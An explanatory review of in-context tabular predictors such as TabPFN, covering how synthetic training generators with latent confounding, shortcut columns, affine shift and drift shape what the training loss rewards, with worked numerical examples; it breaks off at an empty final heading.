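# Training predictors on synthetic tasks with confounding, shortcuts and distribution shift: what the evidence shows

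## Background: predictors trained on artificial datasets, and how test data can differ

Tabular data has one row per item, such as a loan, patient or payment, and one column per recorded attribute. The usual task is to predict one column, the label, from the others, the features. For about two decades, the standard method was to fit a new ensemble of decision trees to each table. Since 2022, in-context predictors have overtaken these ensembles on the common benchmarks. An in-context predictor is a neural network that takes a labelled table as input and predicts labels for new rows without changing its weights. Its developers train it once, in advance, mostly or wholly on artificial tables.

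The generator, the program that draws those tables, determines most of the predictor's behavior because it sets which relationships between columns appear in training and how often. Real tables contain misleading columns, lack important ones and go out of date. Some researchers have therefore begun to build these defects into the artificial tables, hoping the predictor will rely less on misleading columns. Whether this works depends on what the training rewards, and the evidence that it works depends on the kind of test the researchers ran.

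### Training on artificial tables

The method goes back to Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, who named such a model a prior-data fitted network, or PFN. The best-known PFN is the one that Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *TabPFN*, built for small classification tables. Its generator rests on structural causal models (SCMs). An SCM is a set of equations that computes each variable from its direct causes and some random noise, and one can draw it as a graph with an arrow from every cause to its effect. Training repeats the following steps:

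1. Draw an SCM at random, including the graph, the function at each node and the noise. Simple graphs with few nodes come up more often than complicated ones.
2. Pick some nodes as features and one as the label. The remaining nodes stay out of the table.
3. For every row, draw fresh noise, push it through the equations and record the values at the chosen nodes. To get classes, cut the label's numeric range into intervals.
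4. Split the rows into support rows, which go to the network with their labels, and query rows, whose labels it must predict.
5. Feed both to a transformer (the architecture behind large language models), compute the loss on the query rows and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it.
6. Discard the table and draw a new SCM.

The first TabPFN was trained on 18,000 batches of 512 tables, about 9.2 million tables in all, in 20 hours on eight graphics cards. Half of the tables came from a simpler generator based on random neural networks, and later versions dropped that generator. The second version was trained on about 130 million tables, according to Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), whose paper *TabPFN* explains the method for statisticians.

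After training, the weights stay fixed. An analyst gives the network the labelled rows of a real table as support rows and the unlabelled ones as query rows, and the network returns a probability of each class for each query row in a single pass.

The predictor is not a causal model, even though the generator uses causal equations. A feature in an artificial table may be a cause or an effect of the label, and using either helps the network predict the label. Hollmann and colleagues place their model at "rung 1.5" of the ladder of causation, where the first rung is association and the second is predicting the effects of interventions. Their network predicts by association, on the assumption that structural causal models (SCMs) describe common datasets well.

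The architecture also limits how well a predictor can detect a change in the population. In TabPFN and in Google's more recent model, described in *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026), each query row draws information from the support rows and itself, but not from other query rows. The network therefore cannot compare the query rows as a group with the support rows. It can detect a change only through an unusual value in the single row it is predicting.

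### What the network approximates

The loss on a query row is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true label. A confident correct answer costs little (0.11 for a probability of 0.9) and a confident wrong one costs a lot (2.30 for a probability of 0.1). Müller and colleagues proved that driving this loss down pushes the network's output towards the posterior predictive distribution:

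$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \varphi)\; p(\varphi \mid D)\; d\varphi$$

Here D stands for the support rows, x for the features of a query row, y for its label and φ for one possible data-generating process, such as one SCM. p(φ | D) is the probability of that process given the support rows. It is high if the generator draws φ often and φ explains the rows well. p(y | x, φ) is the prediction if φ were known to be the right process. The formula averages these predictions, weighting each by the probability of its process. Suppose only two SCMs could have produced a table of loans, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the first gives a certain borrower a 0.9 chance of default while the second gives 0.3. The predicted chance of default is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. On this reading, the generator acts as a Bayesian prior, which is why much of the literature calls it one.

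Minimising the loss on held-out labels moves the network's output towards the probability the formula gives. Among all the artificial tables with exactly these support rows and this query row, the query labels would still differ, since different SCMs can produce the same support rows. If 78 per cent of those labels were "default", predicting a probability of 0.78 would give the lowest average loss, and the formula computes that same share. Formally, the expected loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the network's output, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two agree. For Gaussian processes, where the exact answer is available, Müller and colleagues found the network's curves nearly indistinguishable from it.

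The proof covers tables that the generator could have produced, and the network's output matches the Bayesian prediction exactly only if the network is flexible enough to represent it. For a real table, the output is roughly what a Bayesian would predict if they assumed the generator had produced that table.

In that account, the same φ normally appears in both terms of the formula, so the process that produced the support rows must also produce the query row. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) explain in *When to Trust a PFN* that the usual generators draw support and query rows independently from one process. PFNs are therefore designed for data without shift, and their accuracy can fall at deployment without warning. Published descriptions of individual generators are consistent with this. The generator released by Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026) in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* shuffles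 the rows before the split, and the baseline generators in *Shaping the Prior* (2026) contain no distribution shift. Training on real data does not necessarily help. *FTFM* (2026) mixes artificial and real tables in equal parts, but it samples the rows of each real table uniformly before dividing them, which removes any difference between early and late rows.

### How query rows can differ from support rows

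For example, a bank might have a table of last year's loans. The features are the borrower's debt relative to income and the branch that made the loan, and the label is whether the borrower defaulted. Last year the North branch ran a campaign aimed at people whom other lenders had refused, but the table does not record which borrowers the campaign brought in.

The campaign is a latent confounder, an unobserved variable that influences both a feature (the branch) and the label (default). In medical tables, the term more often refers to a variable that influences both a treatment and its outcome. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients and the table doesn't record how sick they were, the drug will look harmful.

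Because of the campaign, the branch column predicts default even though borrowing from North does not cause default. It becomes a shortcut feature if that relation weakens or reverses in the query rows, for example because the campaign has ended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines the term similarly, as a feature that helps on test data like the training data and fails elsewhere. A latent confounder alone does not harm prediction. While the campaign runs, the branch remains informative and a good predictor should use it. TabPFN's generator routinely leaves nodes out of the table (step 2 above), so its training tables already contain many hidden common causes, but those causes do not change between support and query rows.

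Covariate shift means that the distribution of the features changes while the distribution of the label given the features stays the same. For example, the bank starts lending to students, so high debt becomes more common, but borrowers with the same debt at the same branch default as often as before. Predictions can still get worse, because the support rows may contain few borrowers like the new ones.

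Under concept shift, the distribution of the label given the features changes. For example, when interest rates rise, borrowers with the same debt load become more likely to default. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) also lists prior-probability shift, in which the label's frequency changes. For example, the share of fraudulent payments might double while fraudulent and honest payments each look the same as before.

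Temporal drift is change in the data-generating process over time, and it can combine any of these shifts. A table of card payments drifts if fraudsters change their tactics every month to get past the detection model. Helli and colleagues formalize drift by giving every row a time index and letting the row's distribution depend on it. The predictor gets rows from earlier periods and must predict for later ones, knowing which period each row belongs to. Their real-world examples include mortality models for intensive care that failed to adapt to COVID-19 patients.

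Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on which columns were recorded. For the bank, the end of the campaign is a concept shift because the default rate for a given debt and branch changes. If the table also had a column marking campaign borrowers, the same event would be a covariate shift, because there would be fewer campaign borrowers but the risk for each kind of borrower would stay the same. Helli and colleagues attribute much of the shift in real tables to hidden variables such as policy changes and equipment updates, so this kind of concept shift is probably common.

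### Why ordinary held-out accuracy misses a shortcut

Most benchmarks use independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) evaluation, in which the test rows are a random sample from the same data as the training rows. In out-of-distribution (OOD) evaluation, the test rows come from another period, place or group, or from a process that the experimenter has altered. The shift gap is performance on in-distribution test rows minus performance on OOD test rows.

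Suppose the bank sets aside 1,000 of last year's loans at random, half of which ended in default. High debt matches default in 90 per cent of them, and so does the North branch. The two columns' errors are independent among defaulters and among repayers. The next year, the campaign is over. Debt predicts default as well as before, but the branch no longer helps predict it. If the predictor that uses both columns guesses whenever they disagree, three predictors score as follows.

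| What the predictor relies on | Accuracy, same year | Accuracy, following year | Shift gap | Worst-group accuracy, same year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt only | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 90% |
| Branch only | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 0% |
| Both equally | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 45% |

The three predictors are equally accurate on the randomly held-out loans, and a larger sample from the same year would not change that. Their accuracy differs only on the following year's loans. The training loss, however, already differs on the first year's loans. With well-calibrated probabilities, it averages about 0.18 for the predictor that uses both columns and 0.33 for either column alone. A network trained on the assumption that query rows resemble support rows should therefore use the branch, and would be right to under that assumption.

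The last column gives a partial solution, worst-group accuracy. This is the model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, with subgroups defined by label and shortcut feature. Here the branch-only rule misclassifies all 50 borrowers who defaulted at other branches, so they can be the worst group. But someone has to suspect the branch column beforehand, and the data must contain exceptions to the shortcut. If every defaulter had borrowed from North and every repayer from another branch, there would be no such group to check.

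*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* describes a toy task in which the category of a drawn shape, star or moon, correlated with its position in the image. A standard fully connected network learned to classify the shapes by position.

### The models of 2026 and what their makers disclose

The strongest in-context predictors for tables are all recent and include TabPFN-3.5, Google's TabFM, Amazon's Mitra-v2, TabICLv2 from the French institute Inria, and NVIDIA's Kumo Tabular. Kumo Tabular came out in November 2026 and ranked first on eight benchmarks. These predictors are trained mostly or entirely on artificial tables, which are usually generated with SCMs. Kong and colleagues trained TabFM only on such tables. *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) attributes that model's gains to a wider mix of artificial data. Some variants also use real tables. For example, Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN,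 continued training one version, Real-TabPFN-2.5, on real datasets.

Developers vary in how much they disclose about their training data. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, released their generator along with the code for training and inference, and the Kumo team did the same. In these cases, outsiders can check what the training tables contained. *Mind the Gap*, a survey of the field in May by Davies, Silva Filho and Ajmeri (2026), found that the makers of TabPFN and of the original Mitra had not published enough for others to reproduce their training tables.

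Davies and colleagues studied the generator of TabICL, the predecessor of TabICLv2, and found that its tables look little like real ones. A simple classifier told them apart from tables scraped off the web almost without error, and by the study's measure they covered about 9 per cent of the web tables. A search over more than 86,000 settings of the generator barely made its tables more realistic. Yet a real table's distance from the artificial ones showed no significant correlation with how well TabICL ranked on it. This is reassuring about the gap between artificial and real tables, but it leaves open what happens when the support and query rows of one real table differ from each other.

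TabPFN's recent generators no longer keep to the same-process assumption. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on the version released in May, lists a "temporal prior", in which the SCM evolves in discrete time steps, and an "out-of-distribution prior", which adds prediction tasks under shift and moves from interpolation to extrapolation. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), published in September, adds grouped tables in which the query rows come from a different group than the support rows, as when a model is used at a new hospital. The report describes this generator in one paragraph, without giving the share of such tables or explaining how the groups differ. The same release also doubled the width of the network and changed how it encodes each cell, so the published comparison cannot show how much of any improvement over TabPFN-3 on shifted data is due to the generator.

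## How a generator injects each disturbance, and what the training loss then rewards

O'Prior is a generator designed to put confounding, shortcuts and shift into its artificial tables. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues at the company Lexsi Labs describe it in *Shaping the Prior*, which the machine-learning conference ICML lists as *What You Pretrain On Matters*. They define the disturbances precisely enough that one can work out on paper how a network should behave to minimise its loss on such tables. The network should use the confounded columns, predict more cautiously under the affine change and drift, and limit its reliance on a misleading column only where the generator has added shortcuts.

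Every table goes through three stages. An SCM produces the raw columns and the label. A second stage makes the columns look more like real ones, for example by skewing them, adding noise and deleting values. Finally, a stress module randomly switches each of four disturbances on or off for that table: a latent confounder, shortcut columns, an affine change to query features (multiplying a column by one number and adding another) and drift over time. Training starts with mild settings and moves to harder ones. The paper does not state how strong the disturbances are or how often each occurs, so the equations show which behavior the loss rewards but not how much of it O'Prior produces.

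### Preprocessing statistics come from support rows only

The second stage scales and clips columns, which requires statistics such as the mean. If the generator computed them from the whole table, the transformed support rows would carry information about the query rows that no predictor has in real use. O'Prior therefore allows a query value to depend only on itself and on the support rows:

$$\tilde{x}_{tj} = h_j(\{x_{sj}\}_{s \le n},\, x_{tj}), \qquad t > n$$

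Here x_tj is the value of column j in row t, rows 1 to n are the support rows, and h_j is the transformation for that column. Suppose incomes in the support rows have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and the generator clips values more than three standard deviations from the mean. The limits are then 10 and 70, so a query income of 90 becomes 70, even if half of the query rows have incomes above 70.

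This rule prevents leakage and does not by itself make a network more or less reliant on shortcuts, but it does affect how much of a shift reaches the network. The O'Prior experiments use a small network, a simplified version of TabPFN from *nanoTabPFN* (Pfefferle, Hog and colleagues, 2025). It standardises every feature with the mean and standard deviation of the support rows. If it standardised the query rows with their own mean and standard deviation instead, any affine change with a positive multiplier would disappear before the first layer. Under the support-only rule, the change stays in the data and the network has to handle it.

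### What the best predictor can draw on

For tables with shift, the Bayesian prediction that the network approximates becomes:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p_{\text{query}}(y \mid x, \varphi)\; p(\varphi \mid D, x)\; d\varphi$$

The process φ now includes the disturbances as well as the SCM, so the query labels may follow a different rule from the support labels. The weight of each process, which depended only on D in the earlier formula, now also depends on x. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues, 2026) proves that one can safely leave x out of the weight if the generator draws the feature distribution independently of the rule that links features to label. SCM generators generally don't do this, because the same random equations produce both.

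To check which version training produces, Kobialka and colleagues trained TabICL on a small generator for which they could calculate both versions exactly. TabICL's output followed the version that includes x. Their analysis assumes that support and query rows come from the same process, but the argument also applies to shifted rows, because the true probability given the inputs minimizes the expected logarithmic loss. The difference between the two versions is large for shortcuts, because a single query row's features can reveal that a shortcut has reversed.

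The other query rows don't help, because Pfefferle and colleagues still process each query row separately, as TabPFN does. Adding or removing query rows therefore cannot change the predictions for the rest.

### Latent confounding

For each row, the generator draws a value z of an unobserved variable and adds a multiple of it to some of the columns and to the label:

$$\tilde{x}_{tj} \leftarrow \tilde{x}_{tj} + \alpha_x z_t, \qquad \tilde{y}_t \leftarrow \tilde{y}_t + \alpha_y z_t$$

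The variable z stays out of the table. The multipliers α_x and α_y are the same in support and query rows. (For class labels, the addition only makes sense on the numeric score, before the generator cuts it into classes.)

The training loss rewards the model for using a confounded feature, although *Shaping the Prior* says the shared factor requires the model to "distinguish genuine predictive signal from confounded association". Suppose a feature, a label and a shared factor z are independent, each with variance 1, and the generator adds 0.5z to the first two. The feature and label now each have variance 1.25 and their covariance is 0.25, so they correlate at 0.2 in both the support and query rows. The best linear prediction of the label is 0.2 times the feature, which lowers the mean squared error from 1.25 to 1.20. A network that ignored the feature because it has no causal effect on the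 label would have a higher loss.

The reward for using the confounder z grows with the number of columns it affects. One affected column explains 4 per cent of the label's variance. With 12, a network can average out their separate noise, estimate z fairly well and explain 15 of the 20 per cent that z accounts for. This part of O'Prior therefore trains the network to reconstruct hidden common causes, which is useful as long as those causes keep acting in the same way.

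The training loss penalises reliance on the confounder only if the generator changes the confounder's effect between support and query rows. Suppose z still raises the feature in the query rows but now lowers the label. The rule fitted to the support rows then has a mean squared error of 1.40, which is worse than the 1.25 from ignoring the feature. *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, a library for testing robustness, simulates this type of change. Its confounder is the source of a record, such as a hospital, and the association between source and label differs between training and test data. Models trained in the ordinary way, to minimise average error, proved vulnerable to such changes. A generator can also make the prediction target the outcome after someone sets the feature from outside, as the developers of some causal models do. In the example above, the correct prediction would then not depend on the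 feature.

### Affine changes to query features

For some columns, the generator multiplies the query values by a number a and adds a number b, leaving the support values as they were:

$$\tilde{x}_{tj} \leftarrow a_j\, \tilde{x}_{tj} + b_j, \qquad t > n$$

*Shaping the Prior* presents this as covariate shift, but in the terms of the background section it is a concept shift. The generator fixes the label before altering the feature, so the change does not meet the strict definition of covariate shift, which *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) also uses. Suppose the label equals the feature, y = x, and the query rows report 2x + 1. A query row with the value 5 has a true x of 2 and therefore a label of 2, while the pattern in the support rows gives a label of 5. This resembles a hospital replacing a measuring device with one that uses a different scale.

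A generator of true covariate shift would instead move the query features before computing the labels from the moved values. A query row with the feature value 5 would then have the label 5, and the loss would reward a network for extending the rule from the support rows to new values, which O'Prior's version penalises.

Suppose x has mean 0 and variance 1, y = x, and the generator adds one random offset b, also with mean 0 and variance 1, to the whole column in the query rows. From a single query row, the network cannot tell how much of the value is offset. On average half of it is, so the best prediction is half the observed value. This gives a mean squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for the rule fitted to the support rows. If other columns also predict the label, the network should shift weight towards them, especially when the suspect value lies far outside the support range or is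 inconsistent with the rest of the row. The equation applies equally to stable and misleading columns, so it trains the network to rely less on any single column.

If the network could read all the query rows together, it could estimate the offset from their average and subtract it. But this would be correct only because O'Prior moves features in this one way. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) gives an example in which a sensor reading z predicts an outcome, and the best prediction in the original data is z/2. In the new data, the readings have a mean of 2 and a variance of 2. The best prediction is still z/2 under covariate shift, but it is z/2 + 1 if the outcomes have risen and the sensor works as before.

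A third possibility, O'Prior's disturbance, is that the outcomes are unchanged and the sensor now reads 2 units too high. The readings again have a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, but the best prediction is z/2 − 1. For a reading of 4, the three explanations give predictions of 2, 3 and 1. Unlabelled readings cannot show which explanation is correct, however many there are. A network trained on only one type of shift will predict as if every shift were that type.

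### Seasonal and regime drift

For tables whose rows form a sequence, O'Prior can add a seasonal wave to the label:

$$\Delta y_t = A \sin(\omega t + \phi)$$

The amplitude A is proportional to the standard deviation of the labels in the support rows. What the loss rewards depends on whether the network can tell when each row occurred. Pfefferle and colleagues gave nanoTabPFN no encoding of row position, so shuffling the support rows does not change its predictions. It can tell when a row occurred only if a column records the time, and *Shaping the Prior* does not say that the tables include such a column.

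Without such a column, the wave acts as noise. An amplitude of half a standard deviation adds 12.5 per cent to the label's variance over full cycles, and the best response is to predict less confidently. But the query rows come last in the sequence and may cover only part of a cycle. If they cover the quarter around the peak, their labels average 0.45 standard deviations higher, and nothing in the input indicates this.

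With a time column, the network could fit the wave to the support rows and continue it, but only if it was trained to expect waves. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with TabPFN. Given points from a sine curve between −π and π, TabPFN predicted the values between π and 3π with an average error of 226 per cent of the average size of the true values. Supplying the sine and cosine of x as columns reduced the error to 0.1 per cent with the same network weights. The new columns turned the problem into interpolation, because sine and cosine repeat and the later points therefore have the same values in those columns as earlier ones.

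The original points do not determine how the curve continues. A polynomial of degree 9 stays within about 1 per cent of the sine curve on the first interval and then departs from it sharply. Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on how accurately any method, including cross-validation, can choose between two such curves using noisy data from the first interval. If the root-mean-square difference between the curves there is 0.01, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and there are 100 points, the method will be right at most 69 per cent of the time for at least one of the two curves. A generator that always uses sine waves fixes the continuation in advance, which is correct for seasonal sales but wrong for a trend that merely looks like part of a wave.

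O'Prior's other type of drift divides the sequence at one or more random points and applies a different affine change to selected columns in each segment. If the break falls between the support and query rows, this is the same disturbance as in the previous section. If it falls within the support rows, the column's relation to the label is inconsistent across them, which is some evidence that the column deserves less weight. To do better, the network would have to favor the most recent support rows, which again requires each row's time as an input. Helli and colleagues, whose generator lets the causal model itself drift, supply a time index for this reason.

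### Shortcut columns

Here the generator overwrites some columns with a copy of the label plus noise. In the support rows, the column is

$$\tilde{x}_{tj} = \lambda\, \check{y}_t + \epsilon_{tj}, \qquad t \le n$$

and in the query rows it is

$$\tilde{x}_{tj} = s_j\, \rho\, \lambda\, \check{y}_t + \epsilon_{tj}, \qquad t > n$$

Here y̌ is the label standardised with support statistics, ε is noise, and λ sets how strongly the column predicts the label in the support rows. In the query rows, ρ (0 < ρ ≤ 1) can weaken this relation and s_j (1 or −1) can reverse it. The query values depend on the query labels, but this does not break the support-only rule, because that rule covers preprocessing and any effect of a label carries information about the label.

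Weakening alone rewards a smaller weight on strong columns, but it never rewards ignoring them, because ρ is never zero. Only reversal can make a column worthless or harmful. Suppose the label is 1 or −1, a core feature equals the label plus noise with a variance of 1, and a shortcut equals three times the label plus the same amount of noise. A rule fitted to the support rows gives the shortcut three times the weight of the core feature and is 99.9 per cent accurate on rows like them. If the shortcut's relation to the label weakens by half in the query rows, the rule's accuracy falls to 95.9 per cent. The best rule for the weakened column gives the shortcut 1.5 times the weight of the core feature and is 96.4 per cent accurate.

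### An example with reversal

The label and features stay the same, but the generator reverses the shortcut s in the query rows of a fraction q of the tables. The support rows look the same with or without this reversal. The core feature c alone gives 84.1 per cent accuracy, since noise with a standard deviation of 1 pushes it across zero in 15.9 per cent of rows.

With normally distributed noise, the core feature contributes 2c and the shortcut 6s to the log-odds in the support rows. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the label is 1 to the probability that it is −1. A rule that predicts the label from the sum of these contributions is 99.9 per cent accurate in query rows when the shortcut is not reversed and 0.6 per cent accurate when it is.

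In reversed tables, the support-fitted rule assigns very high probability to the wrong label. Its average loss there is about 16 per row, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss and about 0.36 for a rule that uses only the core feature. If one table in 45 is reversed, its average loss over all tables is already higher than that of a rule that ignores the shortcut. Its accuracy, however, stays higher until about one table in six is reversed.

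The best rule allows for both possibilities:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=-1)} = 2c + \log\frac{(1-q)\,e^{3s} + q\,e^{-3s}}{(1-q)\,e^{-3s} + q\,e^{3s}}$$

For a large positive s, the second term approaches log((1 − q)/q), which is 2.2 at q = 0.1, or odds of 9 to 1. The shortcut cannot contribute more than this, however extreme its value, because it always has a 10 per cent chance of pointing the wrong way. The core feature's contribution has no such limit. At q = 0.5 the second term is zero, so the best rule ignores the shortcut.

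| Share of tables with reversal (q) | Most the shortcut can add to the log-odds | Best rule, no reversal | Best rule, reversal | Best rule, average | Support-fitted rule, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 99.9% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 98.1% | 46% | 93% | 90% |
| 30% | 0.8 | 92.2% | 72% | 86% | 70% |
| 50% | 0 | 84.1% | 84% | 84% | 50% |

The third column shows the loss in i.i.d. accuracy. At q = 0.1 the best rule loses 1.8 percentage points on unreversed tables, which means more than 20 times as many errors. At q = 0.5 it loses 15.8 points. This loss is unavoidable, because any rule that gives the shortcut less weight than the support rows justify must do worse on rows that resemble them. In an i.i.d. evaluation on tables with strong shortcuts, a network that had learned the best rule perfectly would therefore score lower than one that had not. O'Prior evaluates its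 networks on standard held-out data and acknowledges that such benchmarks do not fully capture the conditions its stress module was built for.

Reversing a small share of tables also adds little robustness. With 1 per cent reversed, the best rule still fails in nine out of ten rows when the reversal happens. To get most of the way to the core feature's accuracy, the generator has to reverse strong columns in about a third of the tables, which makes i.i.d. performance considerably worse.

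The example also shows why the query row's own features matter. Suppose q = 0.1 and a query row has s = 3 and c = −2. The shortcut points to a label of 1, and the core feature points fairly clearly to −1. If the predictor ignored this disagreement when estimating the probability of reversal, that probability would stay at 0.10 and label 1 would get a probability of 0.90. But such a disagreement is far more common in reversed tables, so taking it into account raises the probability of reversal to 0.86 and lowers that of label 1 to 0.14. The training loss favors the second answer, which is the version that Kobialka and colleagues identified.

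A network that could read ten query rows together would misjudge whether the shortcut was reversed in only about one table in a thousand, because the two features would agree in sign in most rows of an unreversed table and disagree in most rows of a reversed one. It could then use the shortcut at full strength, in whichever direction applied, and be about 99.9 per cent accurate on both kinds of table. Part of the lost accuracy therefore comes from processing query rows separately. Kobialka and colleagues trained a variant of TabICL that accepts extra unlabelled rows as input, and its accuracy on real tables rose by 0.4 to 1.1 points, though they did not test it under shift.

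### From planted columns to real ones

In O'Prior's tables, many strong columns are not planted, and they keep their relation to the label. The relevant q is therefore the chance that a column which looks like this one reverses. If half of all such columns are planted and a fifth of the planted ones reverse, q is 0.1. Planted columns are linear in the label, and their noise is independent of everything else in the row. A network that learned to detect this pattern could discount the planted columns and rely fully on other strong columns, which would give a lower loss than discounting all strong columns. Real shortcuts may not have the same pattern. In the bank example, the branch column is a category that a hidden campaign links to default. This looks more like O'Prior's latent confounding, where the loss rewards using the column.

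When a table has several shortcuts, drawing their signs independently in training can make the network much too confident. O'Prior gives every planted column its own sign s_j. If the generator draws these signs independently, each with a 10 per cent chance of reversal, then three planted columns that agree give odds of 9 × 9 × 9 to 1, or 729 to 1, for the label they indicate. In a real table, three columns such as the ward, the scanner model and the billing code might all reflect the same hospital, so all three fail together when the model moves to a new one. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, the correct odds are only 9 to 1, the same as for one column.

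### Why the support rows cannot settle which feature is stable

In general, the network can't work out from the support rows which strong feature will hold up, so it can't discount only the others, which would be better. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a binary label and two binary features. In the data, the first feature matches the label 75 per cent of the time and the second 85 per cent, with independent errors. The data combine two environments (such as two hospitals) in equal parts, without marking which row came from which.

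Two different processes could produce these data. In one, the first feature determines the label with 75 per cent reliability in both environments, while the second matches it 80 per cent of the time in one environment and 90 per cent in the other. In the other process, the second feature is the stable one, with 85 per cent reliability, while the first matches the label 70 per cent of the time in one environment and 80 per cent in the other. Every combination of values has the same frequency under both processes, so more rows would not help tell them apart. Lin and colleagues prove that for any such mixture in which the unstable features relate to the label, another process yields the same data with a different set of stable features.

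They also tested methods for finding the stable feature without environment labels, using images of handwritten digits in two colors. The stable feature was the digit's shape in one version of the data and its color in the other. One method, EIIL, infers the hidden environments from the behavior of a model that has already learned the shortcut. Its test accuracy was 67.2 per cent when shape was stable and 17.8 per cent when color was. Ordinary training reached 14.5 and 80.1 per cent, and a method given the true environment of each image reached 66.4 and 84.7 per cent. Without that information, each method succeeded on the version of the data that matched its built-in assumption.

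*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies misleading features with the same form as O'Prior's planted columns, a multiple of the label plus noise. It proves that if the multiple is the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the stable features. If the multiple varies enough, the stable features can be identified, and greater variation reduces the number of rows needed. In one simulation, a method found 20 per cent of the stable features when the environments differed less and 100 per cent when they differed more. The paper's general condition requires at least one more environment than there are misleading dimensions, so two hospitals would meet this condition for one misleading column but not for five.

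In O'Prior's equation for the support rows, λ has a single value for the whole table. The network therefore cannot identify the shortcut from those rows, because the shortcut's relation to the label changes only in rows whose labels are hidden. Training can teach the network only how often strong columns fail in general. A generator could instead vary λ between groups of support rows and include a column that marks the groups. The network could then lower its loss by comparing the groups and discounting columns whose relation to the label varies. O'Prior can add a subgroup column, but it uses the subgroups to alter the label, not to vary the strength of the shortcuts.

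Without such groups, whether the network uses a column depends on the generator's assumption, which can be wrong in either direction. Suppose one table contains a laboratory test that detects a disease and another contains a hospital code that is only correlated with it. If the labelled rows have the same pattern in both tables, a network trained with q = 0.5 will ignore both columns, and one trained without reversals will rely on both.

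## Theory and small experiments on covariate shift in linear tasks

Under true covariate shift, the rule that links features to label stays the same, so the predictor does not have to identify which columns will fail. In the simplest case, an exact Bayesian predictor needs no special training for the shift. The Bayesian formula gives a prediction for every possible query row, however rarely the generator produces it, and that prediction is still the right one when the new rows come from an unusual region.

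As the previous section explained, an SCM generator ties the features to the rule, so an unusual query row is also evidence about the rule. Suppose the support rows leave two processes equally likely, and the second produces very large incomes 50 times as often as the first. A query row with a very large income then raises the probability of the second process from 50 to 98 per cent. That inference is wrong if the income is large only because the bank has started lending to richer people.

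If the generator draws the features and the rule independently, adding covariate shift does not change the best possible predictor, only which query rows count most in the loss. A large enough network would therefore lose no i.i.d. accuracy, whereas training on reversed shortcuts always reduces it.

### Where errors can still come from

Even the best prediction is less accurate where the support rows provide little information. Suppose the label is a weight times the feature, plus noise with variance 1, and the weight has a prior variance of 1. After ten support rows with feature values of 1 or −1, the weight's posterior variance is 1/11. The expected squared error is then 1.09 for a query row at 1 and 3.27 for one at 5. Changing the generator cannot remove this increase, because the support rows don't contain the information needed to predict more accurately.

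The generator may also misrepresent the new region. If it produces only straight lines but the real relation bends beyond the range of the support rows, even the exact Bayesian answer will be wrong there.

Finally, the network may approximate the Bayesian answer badly. The training loss is an average over the rows the generator produces, so it hardly constrains the network's output where those rows are rare. For example, if a feature follows a standard normal distribution, only about one row in 1.7 million lies more than five standard deviations from the mean. This is the error that a more varied generator could reduce. Linear tasks are useful for studying it because researchers can calculate the exact Bayesian answer and compare the network's output with it.

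### The single-layer theorem of 2023

The best-known result is in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023), which analyses one layer of linear attention. This layer multiplies the query row's features with those of each support row, then sums the support labels, weighted by these products. Ordinary attention first converts the products into positive weights that sum to one.

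For every training table, the generator draws a new weight vector w from a standard normal distribution. It draws N support rows and one query row from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Λ, which is the same for all tables. Each label is exactly the weighted sum of its row's features, without noise. Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient descent with infinitely small steps, from suitable starting weights, reaches the lowest possible loss for this layer. Given M support rows, the trained layer predicts

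$$\hat{y} = x^\top \Gamma^{-1} v, \qquad \Gamma = \Lambda + \frac{\Lambda + \operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)\, I}{N}$$

Here x is the query row, v is the average of features times label over the M support rows, and tr(Λ) is the sum of the features' variances. If the training tables were long, Γ is close to Λ. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, has the same form but uses the covariance of the support rows in place of Γ. The trained layer keeps the training covariance in its weights and applies it to every new table.

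Suppose a feature has a training variance of 1, and in a new table the label is twice the feature. The average of feature times label in the support rows is 2, so the layer correctly predicts 6 for a query value of 3 and 60 for a query value of 30. Zhang and colleagues call this change in query values a query shift, and it is what the background section defined as covariate shift. Given enough support rows, the layer remains accurate under this shift because a correct linear rule holds for every query value, and it also remains accurate with new weight vectors. If the labels are noisy or depend nonlinearly on the features, its predictions come close to the best linear prediction.

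The paper uses "covariate shift" for a different change, in which support and query rows still match each other but both differ from the training tables. Suppose all feature values in the new table are three times as large, but the rule linking features to labels is unchanged. The average of feature times label is now 18, so for a query value of 3 the layer predicts 54 instead of 6. Multiplying the features by c makes the prediction c² times the correct value. Least squares would divide by the new variance of 9 and correctly predict 6.

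A change in correlation causes similar errors. Suppose the training features were uncorrelated with variance 1, but two features in the new table have a correlation of 0.8. Only the first affects the label, with a weight of 1, yet the layer gives the second a weight of 0.8. For a query row with values 0 and 1, the layer therefore predicts 0.8 when the true label is 0. The support rows contain enough information for least squares to avoid this error, but the layer does not use that information.

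### Varying the covariance during training

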